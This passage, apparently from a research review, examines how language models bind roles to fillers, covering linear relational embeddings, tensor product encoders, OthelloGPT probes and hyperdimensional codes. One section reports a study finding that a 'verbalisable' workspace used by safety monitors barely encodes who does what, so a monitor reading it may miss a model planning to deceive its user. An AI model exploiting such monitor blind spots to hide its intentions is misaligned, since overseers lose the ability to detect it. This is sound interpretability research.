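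They proved that, if every subject has a different answer, a d × d matrix can rank the right answer first for about d² random subject-answer pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. An affine map can send only d + 1 points to arbitrary exact targets, but here the right answer only has to score higher than the alternatives. Perfect scores on the subjects used to fit a map are therefore even weaker evidence than the d + 1 limit suggests.

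Such a memory would also make the Jacobian method misleading. If a model applied W to the subject's vector, the Jacobian would be W itself, whichever subject it was estimated from. The resulting map would give correct attributes for held-out subjects even though their vectors contained no attributes. A probe trained on other subjects would fail on these held-out subjects. Held-out accuracy is therefore better evidence that a subject's vector contains an attribute when it comes from a trained probe than when it comes from a Jacobian map.

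To answer questions about more than one relation, a model's memory must combine the subject with the relation. Nichani and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the first, attention passes the sum of the subject and relation vectors to the MLP, which uses it as a key to look up the answer in a table. The number of weights the table needs is roughly proportional to the number of facts.

The second needs no MLP. The subject adds the vectors of all its answers to the output, and the relation adds the vectors of all the answers it can have. The right answer is the only one in both sums, so it scores highest. This works only if different relations never share an answer, as with presidents and capitals. For a fixed relation, this mechanism is an affine map. Its matrix is essentially the same for every relation, but the offset differs. This resembles Rohweder and colleagues' result in OLMo,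 where the matrices for capitals and largest cities were largely interchangeable. So if an LRE is accurate but its matrix works equally well for another relation, the model may be adding associations instead of reading slots.

Trained networks of many shapes learned a number of facts proportional to their number of weights. Nichani and colleagues also proved that a simplified model with far more subjects than relations learns in stages. It first learns which answers go with a relation, regardless of the subject, so at that stage it answers a question about the capital of France with a random country's capital.

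Ravfogel and colleagues show an even simpler solution for relations that don't share answers. A subject's vector is (v, 0), a relation's is (0, u), and the answer's is their sum, (v, u). With this scheme, 96 numbers are enough for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Each relation is perfectly affine because it only adds a constant, and the map works on new subjects. But the subject's vector encodes only the subject's identity, so editing it to change one answer would change all the others.

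In the experiments with shared answers, random vectors had to be much longer than vectors with readable attributes. This difference can't fully explain why training produces readable attributes, because they also appeared in networks large enough to manage without them. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) treats the associative account as sufficient for disjoint facts, and the geometric account, in which the learned vectors reflect how facts are related, as necessary only when facts depend on each other. It is still unclear why training favours geometry.

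### Binding by addition and by magnitude

Two further experiments used facts given in the prompt, such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP that answers questions about such facts perfectly. According to *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a member of the project, each prompt contained five to eight comma-separated facts followed by a relation and an entity.

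At each comma, one head in the first layer writes an address that identifies the entity and the relation, and another head writes the value. The address is almost exactly a sum:

address = μ + u_E + v_R,

where μ is the same for all facts, u_E depends only on the entity and v_R only on the relation. In *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026), this formula explains 99.8 percent of the variation in the addresses. The second layer compares the question with every address and copies the value from the best match. If the components were orthogonal and had length 1, a fact with the right entity and relation would score 2, apart from the shared part, and a fact with only one of them right would score 1.

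To check that the model uses the addresses, the researchers copied the correct fact's address to another comma. The model's prediction was then split between the values at the two commas. When they also corrupted the original address, the model predicted the value at the other comma.

Adding several addresses together would lose which entity went with which relation, because a sum, unlike a multiplicative binding such as an outer product, contains nothing specific to each pair. For example, Alice's home plus Bob's job would be the same vector as Alice's job plus Bob's home. The network avoids this problem by keeping each fact at a separate comma, so position in the text distinguishes the facts, as role vectors do in Smolensky's code. A model can't use position to separate stored facts about one subject, because those facts share a position.

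Another small attention-only transformer, in *Order by Scale* (2025), encodes the order of items by how strongly it weights them. If a comes before b, the vector might be 0.7a + 0.3b, and if b comes first, 0.3a + 0.7b. Unlike a tensor product or matrix code, this code has no separate directions for "first" and "second". *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) reports that one feature of this network correlates at 0.807 with how much more the network attends to the first item than to the second. Scaling the feature swapped 49.8 percent of all outputs.

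Linear unbinding fails for this code. No matrix U can recover the first item exactly, because 0.7U would have to be the identity and 0.3U would have to be zero. Clean-up can still find the first item, because it has the largest weight. But with three or more possible items, no affine map can always give the second item the highest score, because it would have to score a weight of 0.3 above both 0.7 and 0. Small transformers can thus learn bindings that they use reliably but that an LRE could not fully decode. *Order by Scale* leaves the search for this code in large language models to future work.

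### What carries over to large models

The experiments with random facts show that ordinary training can produce a working role–filler code in a transformer, but the setting favours it. Each subject has its own token, so the token's vector can hold the subject's facts before any layer has run. In a large model, most names consist of several tokens that also appear in many other names, so the early layers have to assemble the subject's attributes using knowledge in their weights. The two accounts of storage could then describe successive stages, in which an associative memory writes the attributes into the subject's vector and later layers select one.

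Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on about 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. It memorised 99.4 percent of the answers. A linear readout from the input vectors ranked the correct first token highest in 71 percent of held-out cases, but a readout from the layer's output did so in only 52 percent. They suggest that the layer replaces some of the attributes at the subject's position because it has to predict the next word there. Hernandez and colleagues proposed the same reason for the sharp drop in their maps' performance in GPT-J's later layers. In a similar experiment where each entity had a single token, readout accuracy exceeded 97 percent.

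Real facts also differ from random ones in ways that affect whether a model needs slots. A network that learns random facts has to store every attribute separately, whereas a model trained on real text can answer many questions from correlated associations. Different real relations also have different kinds of answers, such as countries or instruments, which makes it easier to combine a subject's associations with a general bias towards the right kind. Finally, some real facts appear far more often than others, whereas the small networks were trained on all their facts about equally often.

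The transfer test could help show which of these a pretrained model relies on. Researchers could use the maps for several relations to build a vector for an invented person whose attributes rarely occur together, then insert it at the last token of a name. If the model reads slots, it should give each chosen attribute. If it relies on correlated associations, its answers should shift towards attributes that usually occur together, such as the main language of the chosen country of birth.

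## Fitting role–filler codes to model activations

Researchers can model the whole hidden state with a role–filler code instead of estimating one relation's map at a time. They list the role–filler pairs that the hidden state should contain, calculate the vector that those pairs would produce, and measure how closely it matches the actual hidden state. This is a stricter test than reading one attribute, because the code has to account for everything that varies in the hidden state. So far, the most complete tests have covered lists, sentences and board games rather than stored facts.

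### Predicting a hidden state from its parts

Zhang and McCoy use a small network called a tensor product encoder. It computes the tensor product representation of a list of filler–role pairs, such as (2, first), (1, second), (7, third), and applies an affine map to the result. Training adjusts the filler vectors, role vectors and affine map to bring the output as close as possible to the hidden states of a frozen model.

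The simplest targets were six recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. Each network learned to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and all six were perfect on new sequences. The first half of each network compresses the sequence into one vector, and the second half writes the answer from that vector alone, so the vector must contain every symbol and its position.

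The encoders reproduced most of the variation in these vectors, with an average R² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Zhang and McCoy then gave the fitted vectors to the second half of each network in place of the real ones. The networks still wrote the whole sequence correctly 99.97 percent of the time. A fit can miss some of the variation without affecting the output. For one network that reversed sequences, R² was only 0.83, but every answer was right.

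The sentences all followed the pattern of "the linguist will see the chef", and they used all 29,645 combinations of 77 occupations and five verbs. The roles were subject, verb and object. In three language models, they fitted the last layer's hidden state at the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They also fitted the output of three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search.

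| Model | Type | R² on new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 0.90 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the code fits the language models less well because nothing in their training specifically rewards summarising a sentence at the full stop. Only three words differ between the sentences, so the variation that a sum of three role–filler pairs misses probably depends mostly on combinations of words, such as a judge helping a senator. Such combinations could account for a quarter to a third of the variation in the language models.

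A high R² is also weaker evidence for shared fillers than it seems. The language-model fits used 256-dimensional filler vectors and four-dimensional role vectors for only 82 words and three roles, which is enough dimensions to give each of the 159 possible pairs its own unrelated vector.

### Probes built by unbinding

If the fitted code is right, it should be possible to calculate a linear probe instead of training one. Zhang and McCoy inverted the encoder's affine map, unbound one role and compared the result with the filler vectors. The table gives the accuracy of trained and constructed probes on new sentences. Random guessing would name the right occupation about 1 percent of the time.

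| Model | Subject, trained / constructed (%) | Verb, trained / constructed (%) | Object, trained / constructed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.3 / 89.6 | 100 / 98.0 | 96.5 / 91.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8 / 100 | 100 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
| Qwen3 | 99.9 / 99.7 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 98.3 |

The constructed probes for subjects and objects use the same filler vectors and differ only in which role they unbind. Both succeed, as they should if several linear readouts came from a single code. But the encoder's affine map can still treat the two roles quite differently, so this result doesn't establish that the model has a shared code for occupations.

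The probes for the recurrent networks also show that a linear readout can miss information that a network uses almost perfectly. In one network that reversed sequences, the trained probe identified the first symbol only 58.7 percent of the time and the constructed probe 57.3 percent. Yet when given the fitted code, the second half of that network produced the whole sequence correctly in 99.96 percent of cases, so its nonlinear steps could evidently recover a symbol that one matrix could not. An LRE can therefore have low faithfulness even when the model uses a role–filler code, if the model reads that code nonlinearly.

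Zhang and McCoy tested whether the fitted structure affects language models' behavior by using activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one prompt with the state from another. Their prompts had the form "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". Patching in a state from the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor" can change the answer to "linguist".

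They then calculated the replacement state by swapping the two occupations in the fitted code's subject role. Across layers and token positions, the effects of the calculated and real replacements correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models, so the fitted difference between "actor" and "linguist" is a very good substitute for the real one. However, a model with a separate vector for every role–filler pair would also pass this test, because the edit changes only one role.

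### Leaving combinations out

Withholding some role–filler pairs from the fit can distinguish a shared filler code from a collection of separate vectors, as in the test of a birthplace map on people born in Paris. Zhang and McCoy did this with the recurrent networks by withholding one symbol at each position. On sequences containing at least one withheld pair, the networks wrote the correct answer from the fitted vector 94 percent of the time on average, with two of the six networks at 100 percent and the worst at 82 percent.

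For the embedding models, they withheld seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects. R² averaged 0.95 on sentences with a new pair and 0.97 on other new sentences. They didn't report this test for the language models.

McCoy and colleagues used the same kind of encoder to fit the hidden states of seven language models at the full stop after lists of five nouns and after two-part sentences. To check the fits, they trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding text from the models' real states, then gave it the fitted vectors instead.

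A decoder can do fairly well on new pairs without a shared code, because it may be able to narrow the options to the leftover nouns. Arranging them at random is then correct with probability 1/n! for n new pairs, or one in six for three pairs. The test is informative only with two or more new pairs, since a single leftover noun can be arranged in only one way. At the middle layers, the fitted vectors did substantially better than chance.

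They also applied the method to artificial codes whose structure they knew. The encoder worked on new role–filler pairs when the code combined roles and fillers systematically, and failed when each pair had an unrelated vector. This control makes the result much better evidence than R² alone. The result supports the view that language models reuse a code for nouns across positions in a text, which is one of the conditions for unbinding. It does not show whether they reuse a code for cities across "birthplace" and "place of death".

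The fits also depended on which roles were chosen, not just how many. In networks that manipulated lists of letters, identifying each letter by its distance from both ends gave 21 roles and an almost perfect fit. Identifying each letter by its two neighbours gave a worse fit, even though it used 729 roles and so had more adjustable numbers.

### Replacing a language model's own states

In the tests on full stops, a newly trained decoder read the fitted vectors, so the language model itself might not have used the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore put fitted vectors back into GPT-OSS-20B while it did six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, running short pieces of code, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. They replaced the states of the changing input at every layer and left those of the instructions unchanged.

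In the best code, each token's state contained that token and all earlier ones. Each pair's role combined the positions of two tokens, as in "subject noun, seen from the object's adjective". With these replacements, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on every task. Codes that included only the current token, or that recorded which words had appeared but not their order, did worse.

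They then edited single pairs by subtracting the old pair's vector and adding the new one's. This follows Smolensky's algebra for editing bindings, rather than using a pseudoinverse to find the smallest change. Across 31 types of edit, GPT-OSS gave the intended new answer 90.3 percent of the time on average.

Some edits changed a filler, such as replacing 3 with 8 in "-2 + 3 * -4", which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time. Other edits kept the filler but changed its role. Moving "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject worked in 98 percent of cases, and moving a letter from one list to another in a piece of code worked in 95 percent. A list of the concepts in the prompt couldn't support these role changes, because the concepts stay the same.

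However, the structure was spread over more than one vector. When the researchers edited only the states of the token they wanted to change, filler edits still worked almost as well, but role edits became much less successful. An LRE reads a single hidden state, so it could miss structure spread over several tokens.

McCoy and colleagues also state that their method describes the structure of the vectors, not how the network produces them. A fitted code can contain distinctions that the model lacks. For instance, an encoder that records positions from both ends of a list could perfectly imitate a model that records them only from the left.

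### Concepts without their roles

The verbalisable part of a model's hidden state may hold concepts as an unconnected list, even when the full state records how they fit together. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models in *A Bag of Concepts?*. Their results were mixed overall, but the decoding result was clear. Roles were easy to decode from the full hidden state and almost impossible to decode from its verbalisable part.

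That part comes from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the hidden state that, on average, raises the word's output score. Like an LRE, it uses averaged Jacobians, but it averages them over general text instead of examples of one relation. Gurnee and colleagues call the most active directions at any moment a workspace, which accounts for 6 to 7 percent of the variation in hidden states.

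Dawlah and colleagues wanted to know whether a safety monitor could rely on this workspace. A monitor that finds only the concepts "model", "user" and "deceive" can't distinguish a model that plans to deceive the user from a user who plans to deceive the model. Their experiments used plainer sentences, such as "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The doctor was treated by the nurse". They varied word order and grammar across 2,400 sentences so that a person's role couldn't be inferred from their position.

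They then trained linear probes to tell whether a given person was acting or being acted on, a task where guessing would be right half the time. One probe was trained on the full hidden state at the end of the sentence, one on only its 16 most active lens directions, one on what was left after removing those directions, and one on a random 16-dimensional subspace.

| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Gemma-3-27B-IT (%) |
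|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Hidden state without the lens directions | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random subspace | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Lens directions | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

The lens directions contained less readable information about roles than random ones, and removing them from the hidden state made little difference. Probes that could multiply pairs of features, which reading bound pairs might require, didn't close the gap. The comparison with the random subspace isn't quite even, because the researchers chose new lens directions for each sentence but kept the random ones fixed, and fixed directions are easier for a linear probe to use. Still, 57 to 59 percent is far below the 98 to 99 percent available in the full state.

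The causal tests are less conclusive. In the first, the researchers pushed the hidden state along a direction that should make the model name a particular person as the one who acted. This changed the answers as intended in both Gemma models. If the push had changed the binding itself, its effect should have depended on the person's role in the sentence. But the effect depended on role no more than it did when they used a direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence.

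This negative result is weak evidence, because another edit through the lens also failed. Swapping the lens components for two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should have made the model more likely to name the second person. That probability changed by less than 0.005 in every model, well below the 0.05 that Dawlah and colleagues had required. They acknowledge that their edits may have been too weak to reach the binding.

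The second causal test removed the ten most active lens directions at the person's name. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about who did what fell from 99 to 74 percent, while the model still correctly answered 92 percent of questions about which person matched a professional cue. Removing a random subspace barely reduced accuracy. Qwen lost very little accuracy, and the smaller Gemma model got worse at both kinds of question, so its result is hard to interpret. The verbalisable directions therefore contribute to binding in at least one model, even though a probe can't decode the roles from them.

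One further result looks like evidence against a role–filler code but isn't. At the end of the sentence, probes trained on two pairs of people did worse than chance on a third pair, even with the full hidden state (28 percent). Dawlah and colleagues put this down to the design of the probes, and the algebra suggests why. Let d and n be the fillers for the doctor and the nurse, and a and p the roles of the person acting and the person acted on. Exchanging the two people's roles changes the code by

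(d − n)(a − p)ᵀ.

This difference depends on the people as well as the roles, so a direction learned from doctors and nurses may not work for drivers and passengers. An unbinding map could transfer because it would return whoever fills the acting role instead of testing whether a particular person does.

The main lesson for LREs is that the lists of associated words that Geva and colleagues and Rohweder and colleagues read from subjects' vectors could look the same whether or not the vectors have slots. LREs may also mostly read the verbalisable part of a subject's vector, while the offset determines the relation. This would fit the finding that the matrices for capitals and largest cities are largely interchangeable, but none of these studies tested this possibility on stored facts.

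### Facts stated in the prompt

Dawlah and colleagues credit Feng and Steinhardt (2024) with showing that role–filler information can be recovered from the full hidden state using binding IDs, vectors that mark which entity and attribute in a prompt belong together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt later introduced propositional probes, which are used to look for whole statements in a subspace of the model's activations. Dawlah and colleagues' negative result concerns the narrower workspace, so it doesn't contradict either finding.

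In both cases, the facts are in the model's context, and the entity and its attribute occupy different tokens. The model can label the two tokens as a pair, or give each fact an address, as the small transformer did with comma-separated facts. Neither method can separate stored facts about one subject, because those facts share a token.

Dhayalkar's idea that attention itself approximates unbinding remains a proposal. The fits to GPT-OSS don't establish it, because they concern the structure of the hidden states, not the operation that reads them.

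### Othello squares as roles

In a board game, the squares are obvious roles and their contents are obvious fillers. OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer, learned to predict legal moves by training on the moves of 20 million Othello games. Earlier researchers found that linear probes could decode the whole board from its hidden states. The probes used 192 directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and three possible contents: the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing.

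Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for a common structure behind these directions. Their probe first turns a hidden state into a matrix B with a trained linear map. It then scores content c on square s as

r_sᵀ B f_c,

where r_s is a vector for the square and f_c a vector for its content. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for contents, the probe was 99 percent accurate, the same as the separate linear probes, with 57.5 percent as many parameters.

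Only part of this is evidence of sharing. Two dimensions can represent any set of scores for three contents, because only the differences between the scores affect the prediction. Lee and colleagues point out that with 64 dimensions for the squares, the new probe would just be the old ones rewritten, so all of the real compression comes from fitting 64 squares into 52 dimensions.

To check that this was more than ordinary compression, they reduced the rank of the 192 trained linear probes. With the same number of parameters as the tensor product probe, the reduced probes were only 85 percent accurate. Low-rank probes trained from scratch would have been a fairer comparison, because the tensor product probe was trained under its constraints from the start.

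One control gave each of the 192 combinations of square and content its own random vector and represented a board as the sum of the 64 vectors that applied. In this rival code, roles share no fillers, so "black on D3" has nothing in common with "black on D4". The tensor product probe also reached 99 percent accuracy on these artificial vectors. Its accuracy on OthelloGPT therefore can't show that the network uses the same code for a piece's colour on every square.

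The square vectors did distinguish OthelloGPT from the control. In OthelloGPT, about 60 percent of a square's nearest neighbours among the learned vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distances between squares in rows and columns explained 54 percent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24 percent for the random code. OthelloGPT's activations therefore contain information about how the squares, which are the roles, relate to each other, but this doesn't show whether the roles share fillers.

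Lee and colleagues also replaced one square's old pair with a new one in B, translated the change back into the hidden state and checked which moves the model predicted as legal. These matched the legal moves on the altered board almost perfectly, even after several edits at once. Adding the ordinary linear direction for the new content worked just as well, so the results don't favour the tensor product account. Lee and colleagues say they aren't claiming that OthelloGPT performs tensor products or uses separate components for squares and colours.

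### Binding a country to its currency

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) fitted a code to material that includes real-world facts. Their prompts were analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", whose answer is "peso". The prompts covered 44 kinds of pair, including currencies, nationalities, gender opposites and forms of a word, along with some arithmetic.

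The researchers chose the code in advance. Each of 2,996 concepts got a random vector of 4,096 numbers, all 1 or −1. To bind two concepts, they multiplied the vectors number by number. Multiplying by the same vector again undoes the binding, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. Writing this multiplication as ⊙, the code for the example is the sign of each number in

Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso.

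Multiplying the code by the vector for Mexico gives a noisy version of the vector for "peso". Comparing this result with all the stored concepts can remove the noise.

Bronzini and colleagues then trained a neural network to produce this code from a language model's hidden states. They took the hidden states at the last token of the unfinished analogy and combined those from the second half of the layers into one vector. They trained the network on analogies written compactly with colons and equals signs, and tested it on the version in words. Across six language models, it ranked the right concept first 83 percent of the time. In two controls on Llama 3.1, accuracy was only 8 percent with shuffled hidden states and 10 percent when the researchers queried the code with unrelated concepts.

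These controls show that the network uses its input, but they don't show that the language model has bound Mexico to the peso. The training prompts included the same pairs as the test prompts, and the network has 55 to 71 million parameters, depending on the model, so it could have learned for itself that a prompt about Mexico and currencies calls for "peso". Bronzini and colleagues tried to limit this problem by changing the wording, but acknowledge that they couldn't measure how well that worked.

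The ambiguity matters most where the probe and the language model give different results. For about half of the analogies, the right word wasn't among Llama 4 Scout's five most likely predictions. In 70 percent of those cases, the probe still found the right concept and the one it belonged with. The model may have represented the answer without predicting it, or the probe may have supplied an answer the model didn't represent. Testing the probe on pairs withheld from training would help separate these explanations.

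The code also differs from the one that LREs would need. It binds Mexico, as the role, directly to the peso, as the filler, and has no vector for "currency", so it doesn't represent how the two are related. The probe reads the final token, after the model has processed the example and can infer the relation, whereas an LRE reads the subject's vector before the question. Because the map from hidden state to code is nonlinear, success wouldn't imply that an affine map could do the unbinding.

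### The missing comparison for stored facts

None of these studies both fits one shared code across many factual relations and compares its unbinding maps with LREs. Two come close. Bronzini and colleagues cover many relations, but they have no relation vectors and compare their probe with tools other than LREs. Christ and colleagues' tensor network generates maps for many relations but doesn't require the maps to share a filler code.

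The fits to sentences show that ordinary language models can combine words and positions systematically, which makes a shared code for stored facts more plausible. But such a code is less necessary for stored facts, because each filler occurs in only a few roles.

The experimenters also chose the roles, and in the sentence experiments they could vary every filler independently. Real attributes are correlated, so an encoder could fit well even if the model stores only general associations. A subject's vector contains much that isn't on any list of relations, which would lower R² without being evidence against the code.

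A direct comparison would treat relations as roles and their answers as fillers, and fit the encoder to subject representations. The filler vectors would need fewer dimensions than there are answers, and the researcher would withhold some role–filler combinations from the fit, as in the Paris test. The control would be an artificial code that gives each role–filler pair an unrelated vector, as it was for Othello.

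The fitted code would then supply a map for each relation, and the researcher could compare it with that relation's LRE. Similar accuracy wouldn't show that the two maps match, because different maps can produce the same answer from different information. Lee and colleagues compared the directions of their constructed and trained probes, and the same comparison could work for LREs. If the encoder predicted the withheld combinations but the LREs and the fitted maps read different directions, the model would have a role–filler code and the LREs would not be its unbinding operators.
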